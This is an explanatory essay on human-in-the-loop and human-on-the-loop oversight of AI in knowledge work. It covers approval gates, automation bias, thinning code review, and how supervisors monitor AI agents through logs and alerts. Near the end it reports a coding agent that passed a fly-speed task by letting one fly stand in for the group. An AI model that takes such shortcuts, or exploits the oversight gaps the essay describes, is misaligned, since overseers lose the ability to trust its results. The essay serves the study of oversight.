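# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI in knowledge work, and the demand for subject-matter experts

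## What it means to be in the loop or on the loop

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop are two ways of keeping a person involved in an AI system's work. A human in the loop has to contribute something, usually an approval, before any result can go out. A human on the loop supervises. Results go out by default, but the person can stop them, change them or correct the process behind them. The terms come from control engineering and the debate over autonomous weapons. People now also apply them to knowledge work, where AI drafts reports, analyses, diagnoses and decisions that others will rely on.

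A consultancy that advises companies on tax and regulation might use an AI system to draft memos to clients, each explaining a rule and what the client should do about it. If the firm holds every memo until a partner approves it, the partner is in the loop, and the point where the memos wait is an approval gate. If she is ill on Thursday, that day's memos stay in the queue.

The firm could instead send the queued memos to the client automatically at five o'clock. The partner would then be on the loop. She would supervise live and could open any memo before five to stop or rewrite it, but any she left alone would go out as written.

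She might also supervise on the loop with a delay, seeing nothing until the end of the month, when she reads a sample of the memos clients have already received. She can't stop those memos, but if the system keeps getting a filing deadline wrong, she can have the fault fixed before the next batch. Or she can set limits in advance on what the AI may send by itself (summaries of published rules, for example, but not advice on a disputed tax position) and revise them as she sees how they work.

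A firm can combine these forms of oversight. The same partner might approve the disputed tax memos one by one, watch the five o'clock queue for the rest, and read her monthly sample.

### Where the terms come from

The loop is the feedback loop of control engineering, in which a controller measures what a machine is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, and acts on the difference. A crane driver working by hand is part of that loop. Under supervisory control, a computer runs the loop, and human operators watch it, give it occasional new instructions, and step in when they see a need. In some set-ups, the machine runs by itself and a person checks on it to make adjustments. In others, it carries out one instruction, reports back, and waits for the next.

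An early and influential ten-level scale of automation originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people operate submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000, and Shneiderman reprints it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The table shortens the wording of each level, and its last column explains what the wording implies when the person does nothing.

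| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards | The action has gone ahead |
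| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request | The action has gone ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it so decides | The action has gone ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The action has gone ahead |

Parasuraman and his co-authors also split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can operate at a different level of automation at each stage. The consultancy's AI might gather its sources unsupervised, at the top of the scale, but need a person's approval, at level 5, before it sends anything.

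Sheridan himself seems to have been uneasy about the scale's influence. Shneiderman quotes him remarking in 2000 that readers had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. Shneiderman objects that a single line running from human control to automation makes designers think they must give up one to get more of the other. He would put the two on separate axes, and he points to devices such as cameras and elevators, which are highly automated but which people still feel they operate. The scale is still used despite this criticism. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of software in which analyst and program take turns working on data, sorts its systems by the ten levels, though it found systems at only five of them. The most autonomous systems it found act alone and then inform the analyst.

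The terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop have an especially long history in the debate over weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch that calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons into three groups. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it can do both without human input.

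Human Rights Watch (2013) explained that the group's 2012 report and this later briefing paper both count some weapons as fully autonomous even though they technically have a human on the loop, because supervision is so limited that the human is in effect out of the loop. The briefing paper discussed a US policy directive that used the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for much the same thing as a human-on-the-loop weapon. Later writing on office work also describes people who hold an oversight position but can't use it.

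### Gate and switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), by Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute, defines the in-the-loop and on-the-loop roles by cause and effect. Baum and Laux argue that describing a person as "in" or "on" something obscures more than it clarifies.

Baum and Laux define the human in the loop in terms of a person H and a decision process P. H is in the loop of P if and only if, and because, no possible run of P can effectively generate an output unless H contributes. The word "effectively" matters because the AI finished writing the memo before the partner saw it, but a memo in a queue has no effect on anyone, and she controls whether it takes effect. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare the person's action to a gate.

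A human H is on the loop of a process P if two conditions hold. First, every default run of P, meaning a run in which nobody outside the process intervenes, effectively generates an output. Second, in at least one possible run, H intervenes and so prevents, modifies or overrides what would otherwise have been the output, or changes P itself. This role is described as corrective, and the person is compared to a switch. The second condition excludes some people who look like supervisors. If the partner reads her monthly sample but has no power to stop a memo, change the system or get anyone else to change it, she is not on the loop.

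On the ten-level scale, the boundary between the two roles falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer executes its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it executes the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux say that the human's role changes in kind here, and the consultancy shows why they are right. On the scale itself, the change looks like another small step, like the one from "a few options" to "one option".

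Suppose sixty memos arrive on a busy day and the partner has time to read twenty. Her screen, her buttons and her afternoon's work are the same whether she is in the loop or on the loop. If she is in the loop, each memo needs her approval, so forty clients are still waiting at five o'clock. If she is on the loop, memos go out unless she vetoes them, so those forty clients receive advice that nobody has read, including any errors in it. On a quiet day, when she reads every memo and agrees with it, a client could not tell the two arrangements apart.

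Baum and Laux concede that live supervision can feel like being in the loop. When a supervising partner pulls a memo and rewrites it, she becomes causally necessary for that memo, as an approver would be. But she is necessary only for the memos she intervenes in, while an approver is necessary for all of them.

The two authors also sort supervision by timing, into three kinds that match the partner's three ways of being on the loop. They call live supervision synchronous, delayed supervision asynchronous, and supervision in advance anticipatory. Supervision is live if the person can intervene before the individual output takes effect, whether that allows minutes or days. Only live supervision can fix the current memo, because the monthly sample and the advance rules act on the process and so affect only later memos.

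Supervision in advance, unlike the other two forms, is easy to confuse with building the system, because every design choice constrains what a system does later. To avoid counting every programmer as a supervisor, Baum and Laux set three conditions. The rules must target a process in live operation, they must fit a particular setting rather than the system's behaviour in general, and the person must be able to inspect what happens and revise the rules. A partner who writes her list of permitted memo types and reviews it each quarter meets all three. A restriction that nobody can revisit while the system runs counts only as design. Baum and Laux expect this form of control to matter more as AI agents become too fast and numerous for anyone to watch. They present this as a claim still to be worked out and give no evidence for it in the paper.

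### Three awkward cases

Routine signatures are easy to classify as in the loop, but the classification can be uncomfortable. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, a paper on digital tasks that resist automation, gives the example of a simple tax return. The arithmetic is trivial and nobody disputes the rules, yet someone must sign the return under penalty of perjury. If the consultancy's partner signs her sixty memos in ten minutes without opening any of them, she is still in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because no memo can leave without her signature.

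The paper accepts this result and keeps a separate term, "human overseer", for the person who does the job properly. Its third definition describes a human overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor the operation consciously and intervene where necessary, and in a position to do so, in order to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. The partner with her ten-minute signatures doesn't meet this definition, but a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may meet it and protect the clients better. Experiments are needed to find out whether approvers in practice read or merely sign, and how far automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other evidence) explains it.

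Baum and Laux also argue, less convincingly, that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, so an approver, as approver, is never an overseer. If she reads every memo carefully and blocks the bad ones, they would say she holds two roles at once, working as part of the process and monitoring it from outside. Their reason is that someone who must keep the process running has an interest in its running smoothly, and may lose the distance that a good check requires. Still, most people would call a careful approver's work oversight, and it is simpler to use the word for both in-the-loop and on-the-loop roles and then ask how well each one works.

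Baum and Laux's classification of batch review can conflict with their own definitions. They class decisions "released only after batch review" as live supervision with some latency, and therefore as on the loop. Suppose a partner at the consultancy reviews the week's memos on Friday before any of them leave. If no memo can go out until she has done her review, then her review is necessary for every output, and she is in the loop by their first definition. Their treatment of required sign-offs supports the same conclusion. She would be on the loop only if the memos went out on Friday evening whether or not she had looked at them. The distinction depends on whether the memos can go out without her review, not on how long they wait for it.

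The same question applies to systems with a timer. The 2025 review of analysts' software describes one that proposes to merge or split items and gives the user a limited time to accept or decline. If nothing happens until the user clicks "accept", the system is a gate with a time limit, even though the limit makes it look like a veto window.

The last of the three is the supervisor who watches and does nothing. The partner reads a memo in the outgoing queue, finds it sound and leaves it alone. If her endorsement was required, she released the memo. If it was not, her attention made no difference to that memo, which would have reached the client at the same time without her. Baum and Laux deny that she was idle. She would have stopped the memo had it been defective, and much of good supervision consists in this. In a sense, her silence also certifies the memo. Because a sound memo is the same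 whether or not she read it, nobody, including the client, can tell from the memo itself whether she did.

### The same words for different things

Few authors use the terms as Baum and Laux do, and some nearly reverse their meanings. In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers to people who label training examples before the model is put to use. It can also refer to a manager who could in theory override an automated hiring recommendation. Under the causal definitions, that manager is at most on the loop.

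*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) proposes a framework for dividing work between people and AI. One module assigns each task beforehand to either the AI or a human expert. An expert who does the task in place of the AI is called the human in the loop. Another module inspects the AI's output and passes doubtful results, typically those with a low confidence score, to an expert who reviews them and corrects them if necessary. This expert is called the human on the loop. So a partner who writes a memo from scratch is in the loop, and a partner who checks a draft with a low confidence score is on it. Under the causal definitions, both would be at a gate, provided the doubtful draft waits for review. The paper uses the terms differently earlier on, describing the human in the loop as taking part in most or all decisions and the human on the loop as a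 supervisor who takes over only after failures or unexpected events.

Li defines the terms differently. He uses human-in-the-loop to mean that the AI makes a substantive recommendation and a person then approves or rejects it. He calls this role merely supervisory and reserves "constitutive" for human-in-the-lead, where the person does the task and the AI supplies analysis and drafts. Baum and Laux use "constitutive" for the kind of approval that Li calls supervisory.

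Much of this disagreement is about terms. Baum and Laux ask whether an output can go out without the person, while Li asks who did the judging. Both can be right about the partner with her stack of finished memos, since nothing leaves without her but she did not form the advice. Li also makes a substantive claim. He thinks review after the fact is close to meaningless for tasks that depend on contested values or personal relationships, such as planning treatment for a cancer patient whose family disagrees about the goals of care. The reviewer would have to redo the whole judgment to know whether the recommendation is right, and the system has already presented it to her as finished. Li argues this mainly from social theory and other people's findings on automation bias. He does not test it, and the causal definitions neither support it nor count against it.

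Software companies also use the term inconsistently. Brightspot, which sells publishing software, has a setting named "Human in the Loop" for the steps of an AI agent's work. When it is on, the agent can pause a step, but does so only if the work reaches a point that needs a person. Temporal, whose software runs automated workflows, publishes an example under the same name. Its workflow pauses for approval when a proposed action seems risky, and cancels the action if the person rejects it or doesn't respond in time.

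Even in Temporal's example, only the risky actions wait for a person, and the rest go through automatically. Taken as a whole, the process strictly fits neither definition. The person is not in the loop, because some outputs go out without her, and she is not on the loop, because some runs stop by default and wait for her. Baum and Laux argue that the label depends on what one counts as the process. They describe a self-driving car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could respond. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. For braking, the driver can at most adjust the settings beforehand. Anyone who hears that a firm keeps "a human in the loop" should therefore ask which outputs this applies to.

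### The definitions from here on

Here, human-in-the-loop means an arrangement in which no result can be released without a person's contribution, such as a required approval. Human-on-the-loop means an arrangement in which results are released by default, but a person outside the process can stop, change or override them, or correct the process. The distinction comes from Baum and Laux, but they define it for a particular person rather than for the arrangement. Under their definition, if either of two partners may release a memo, then strictly speaking neither is in the loop, because neither is necessary, even though every memo still has to pass one of them. Under the definition used here, that arrangement is human-in-the-loop.

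The main reason for choosing the causal definitions is that anyone can apply them by finding out what happens when the person does nothing. They also leave open whether the person contributes anything useful. If the definition of "in the loop" required careful judgment, we could no longer ask whether people in the loop judge carefully, which is the question most of the experiments try to answer. The drawback is that the definition groups a partner who drafts a memo with some help from the AI with a partner who signs what the AI wrote, so writers need to state that difference explicitly where it matters.

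A stakeholder is anyone who relies on the output, pays for it, is accountable for it or is affected by it. In the consultancy, this includes the client and the partner whose name is on the memo. A subject-matter expert is someone with long training and practice in the relevant field who can judge the substance of the output.

Neither arrangement requires a subject-matter expert. A tax specialist and an office manager who hold the same release button are equally in the loop. Baum and Laux's stricter notion of an overseer requires preparation and the ability to reduce risk, but not deep knowledge of tax law. Scaraggi and colleagues distinguish domain experts from end-users who know nothing of the field, but as different roles a person may take in working with an AI system. How much an expert's knowledge adds, beyond having a person there to approve or stop the AI's work, has to be determined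 separately.

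## Approval before release: how the human in the loop works and fails

When the partner at the tax consultancy opens a memo awaiting her approval, her screen may show only the finished text, or it may also show the client's question and the documents the AI drew on. If it shows only the text, she can't check the memo against the question or the documents.

She has four things to check. The facts, such as a filing deadline of 31 March, must be right. The regulation the memo cites must exist and must support the sentence that cites it. The advice must follow from the rule. And the memo must answer the question the client asked. This last check is easy to miss. A memo about selling a building can be correct in every sentence and useless to a client who is leasing one, and she would catch the mistake only by checking the client's email. An exemption that the AI left out is also hard to spot,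 because nothing in the memo shows that it is missing.

The partner then approves, amends or rejects the memo. If she amends it, she accepts whatever she leaves unchanged, and if she rejects it, someone has to redo the work. The system records her name, the time, the version and her decision. A fuller record would also include her changes and reasons.

The approval step ensures that a person acts on every memo, but not that the person evaluates it. The partner, for example, signed all sixty in ten minutes. Apart from the time, the record can look the same whether she read a memo carefully or clicked "approve" within two seconds.

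### Independent judgement and judgement through the system

Besides the distinction between in-the-loop and on-the-loop, Baum and Laux draw a second one about how a person arrives at a judgement. In an arrangement they call complementary, the person could in principle reach the same judgement by independent means. A judge who sees a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending still has the case file and her own legal reasoning. In a hybrid arrangement, the judgement could not have the same content without the system. Their example is a surgeon who operates with a display that draws tissue boundaries over the patient's body. Both the judge and the surgeon are in the loop, but an error in the display becomes an error in what the surgeon sees. Baum and Laux treat the difference between the two arrangements as one of degree.

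By that test, the tax partner's judgement is probably complementary, because she could research the question herself. But whether she did so matters more for checking the AI. If she works out an answer from the client's papers before comparing it with the memo, her answer can differ from the memo's, whereas if she just reads the memo and judges whether it sounds right, she starts from the rule and facts the AI selected.

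### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers can test for automation bias by putting errors into an AI's advice and counting how many people follow the flawed advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues registered a randomised trial of this kind with physicians in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

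The physicians given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with the errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to a summary of the trial by NEJM Clinician.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without AI. Some of the gap may therefore reflect help that the group given bad advice missed, rather than harm from the errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone first. The physicians then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with its sources, and could change their own. Their overall accuracy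 rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

When physicians judged that none of the sources CORA cited supported its wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the citations weren't assigned at random, so physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Still, the result suggests that source-checking at an approval gate can backfire, as when a partner reads the cited regulation and becomes more confident in a wrong memo.

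A run of good advice may also make people more likely to accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on the radiologists' experience.

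People can also doubt the advice and still do worse with it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read written reports of invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. They recommended the right next step in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong, even though their median confidence in the estimate fell from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale when it was wrong. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the less experienced residents.

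Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of physicians who didn't. Their classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes apart. This is some evidence that the physicians didn't simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

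At least one remedy for automation bias has a measured effect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating, averaged from the assessments of three AI models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these aids (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

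The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If all three make the same mistake as the first, the reviewer gets a green light on a wrong answer. A reviewer who trusts the light is also still relying on a system to judge the answer, although a second system makes her more likely to see a disagreement.

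Adding explanations to AI advice seems to be a weaker remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Seeing the draft first

Anchoring is a related problem that begins earlier. The physicians in Chanda's study dropped a view they had already formed, whereas a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form a separate view. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that reviews research on automation, that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making up their own minds. An approval gate normally shows reviewers the AI's draft before they have formed an opinion.

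The obvious remedy is to have the partner answer the client's question before she reads the memo. The system could keep the memo closed until she has read the question and written a two-line answer. If her answer differs from the memo's, she has a reason to look closer. Her answer also stays on record as some evidence that she thought about the question.

It is harder to show how much answering first helps. Every physician in Chanda's study answered before seeing the AI's answer, and they still abandoned a right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. No physicians saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show whether they would have abandoned more right answers that way. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second. So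 an early AI opinion need not do harm on average, but that result doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

An independent first judgement also takes time. If the partner has to work out every answer herself, the AI saves her little more than the typing. A firm could ask for a first judgement only on the disputed memos, or on a random few each day, and use the disagreements to find where the AI goes wrong.

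### Approving under volume

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of their approvals. A developer proposes a code change in a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it merges into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

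The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as much to review. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests that received | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
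| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end, nearly a third of the changes had no human reviewer, and so no human in the loop. Among the people who still reviewed, the median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers paid less attention, but doesn't prove it, because some silent approvals surely followed a careful reading.

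Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with the AI's code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the goal was announced, the AI-labelled ones drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Review seems to have thinned for everybody's code because of the total load.

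The company's quality figures changed little. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. These figures don't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. The merge rate measures how often pull requests got through the approval step, which had become more lenient, so the rate could have stayed stable because the code was good or because reviewers had stopped objecting.

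Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, when someone has found a reason to undo the change. But their share of pull requests can fall while their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.8. Both measures miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-authored changes and found no excess, but they could not link a fix to the code it repaired. They read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and accept that problems could still emerge more slowly. The study covers only one company, which had unusually generous AI budgets.

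Studies differ on how often AI-assisted code changes go unreviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in the open-source projects it covers, most pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Part of the disagreement may come from how changes are counted, since a few very active projects can produce most of the unreviewed changes while the typical project reviews everything. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across 224 organisations, the review rate was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers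 treat AI-written code.

He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as production. A company would set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The advice follows from what went wrong at the company, but the researchers didn't test it there. At the consultancy, the partner might review at most twenty memos a day, and the firm would have to decide openly what happens to the rest instead of letting her read faster.

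The consultancy could also occasionally add a memo with a known mistake to the partner's queue, with the system blocking it from reaching a client. The share of these mistakes she catches is an estimate of her detection rate, which can't be calculated from merge and revert figures. If the share falls on busy days, she is getting more memos than she can review reliably. The estimate depends on which mistakes are planted, since a wrong date is easier to catch than a missing exemption.

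### When the reviewer cannot refuse

Some reviewers would catch more errors if they had more time and easier access to the sources. A partner who reviews sixty memos in a five-hour afternoon has five minutes for each, which may be enough to check a deadline but not to trace an argument through three regulations. More time helps less if the screen shows only the finished text, because she has to find the sources herself.

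Mitchell and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. To approve an agent's next action, a person would need to follow its plan, what it has already done, and the tools and information it is using. The agent produces all this faster than anyone can read it, and keeps asking for permission to go on. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could realistically do it at every decision.

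Reviewers also need enough authority to reject work. Suppose a junior associate at the consultancy approves memos for release, but knows that each rejection delays a client and brings a call from the partner. Although she is formally allowed to refuse, she may reject only memos with glaring mistakes and release the doubtful ones, then take the blame if one turns out to be wrong. Better training in spotting errors wouldn't change this. She needs the right to hold a memo without penalty, and someone to pass it to.

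Requiring reasons can improve or weaken review, depending on who has to give them. A form that demands a written explanation only for rejections makes approving easier than rejecting. One that asks the approver to name the passage supporting the deadline at least directs her to the source. The form would have to ask for something specific, because she could write "checked and correct" without checking anything. An AI system could also fill in the box for her. Mitchell and colleagues propose other forms of deliberate friction in the software, along with rotating reviewers before their attention fades.

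### Whether the reviewer improves the result

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can leave the output worse, because she may also "correct" things that were right. Let *e* be the share of memos that are faulty when they reach her, *d* her detection rate, and *f* the share of sound memos that she spoils. If she properly repairs every fault she detects, the share of faulty memos that leave the gate is

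*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Her review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 memos are faulty, and that she catches 60% of the faults and spoils 2% of the sound memos. She repairs 30 and spoils 19, so the number of faulty memos falls from 50 to 39. If a better AI system produces only 20 faulty memos in 1,000, the same reviewer repairs 12 and spoils about 20, so the number rises from 20 to about 28. This calculation weights all errors equally, but a firm might accept several minor errors from the reviewer to prevent one serious error.

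Experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. The losses were in decision tasks. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what happens at an approval gate.

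Combining people and AI beat either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro's team suggests that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

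Later work qualifies the 2024 average. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulties of overseeing AI, notes that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again found a loss in an almost entirely new set of experiments, which used generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

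AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction for the new analysis, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check and want larger independent audits. The experiments in both analyses also measure average performance on set tasks. These averages don't measure how well a gate stops rare, serious mistakes or whether it makes someone answerable for the result, and an organisation may keep a gate for either reason.

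Reviewers may do better if they find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn. People and AI together did somewhat better in the experiments that told people how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also had this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the results.

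*AutoAnalysis* also found better joint results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding also comes from comparing different studies, and the authors call for controlled experiments to test it. If the consultancy divided the work this way, the AI would assemble the published rules and the partner would decide the disputed points of law instead of approving a finished memo.

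## Supervision after release: how the human on the loop works and fails

If the consultancy sends its memos at five o'clock without waiting for approval, the partner no longer has to judge every memo, but she still has to find the bad ones, some of which will reach clients first. She needs a record of what the system did and, because she can't read all of it, a way to choose what to read.

### From the log to the correction

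For each memo, the log should record the client's question, the sources the AI used, the text, the recipient and the time of sending. The firm can set alerts, which are rules that notify the partner when something in the log looks wrong, such as a citation to a regulation that isn't in the firm's legal database. An alert doesn't hold the memo back, so if she is in a meeting when it appears, the memo still goes out at five.

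Logs of AI agents' work are often too long for supervisors to use. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a guide to supervising AI agents, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and their log was 7,230 words long, about the length of a research paper. Passi and Singh want builders to show supervisors the few cues that reveal a failure while there is still time to act on it.

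Alerts catch only the kinds of fault someone anticipated, so the partner should also read some memos that triggered none. A random sample is the safest choice, though it needs to be larger when faults are rarer. If she picks memos that look interesting, she may find more faults per hour, but she can't use them to estimate how often the system goes wrong.

When she finds a doubtful memo, she needs a standard for deciding whether to intervene. A wrong filing deadline is an easy case, but it is harder to judge a memo that advises caution where a bolder reading of the rule is defensible. Two partners might correct that memo in opposite directions.

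Her possible interventions affect different memos.

| What she does | Memos waiting to go out | Memos already sent | Later memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops or rewrites one memo | Fixes that memo | No effect | No effect |
| Writes to a client with a correction | No effect | Fixes that advice, if the client hasn't acted on it | No effect |
| Pauses the system | Holds them all | No effect | None until it restarts |
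| Changes a rule | No effect unless the system redrafts them | No effect | Changes them |

Suppose she discovers at the end of the month that the system has been giving the wrong deadline for a form. She can correct one result by writing to the client whose memo she happened to read, and correct the process by putting the right date into the system's reference material. Neither helps the other clients who received the wrong date, so someone also has to search the log for every memo that mentions the form. A client who has already filed late may owe a penalty even after receiving a corrected memo.

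She still has to check that the correction worked. She could ask the system the old questions again, then look for the form in next month's memos. One right answer isn't enough, because an AI system can answer the same question differently each time. She should also read memos about similar forms, since a new rule can cause new mistakes.

### What a supervisor needs before she can intervene

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components. Knowledge means understanding what the system can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret what it is doing. Control covers the limits on its actions, such as which files it may open. Intervention means stopping, redirecting or repairing the work in time.

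Intervention depends on the other three, since a supervisor who can't tell what the system has done doesn't know when to stop it. Passi and Singh found that builders of the agent systems they observed put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. They say this is partly because a confirmation prompt takes less work to build than a record of the agent's actions that a supervisor can follow.

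The fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The team lets the agents run and examines the outputs and logs afterwards. One task used videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. The agent passed because its answer fell within the permitted margin.

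The team examined the agent's method and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, but the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer with other flies. A memo can likewise give a client the right deadline for the wrong reason, and a partner who checks only the date will leave the faulty reasoning uncorrected for the next client.

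Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checks this work by plotting the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds, but it misses some errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for the difference can shift every label by one video frame, while the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

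The team also argued about how much of the method to give the agent in advance. With sparse instructions, the agent had to fill in the method itself and could get it wrong, but by writing detailed ones, the team risked doing the important part of the work for it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones. A partner who sets rules for her memo system faces the same choice, since spelling out every rule of tax law would save her little or no work over writing the memos herself.

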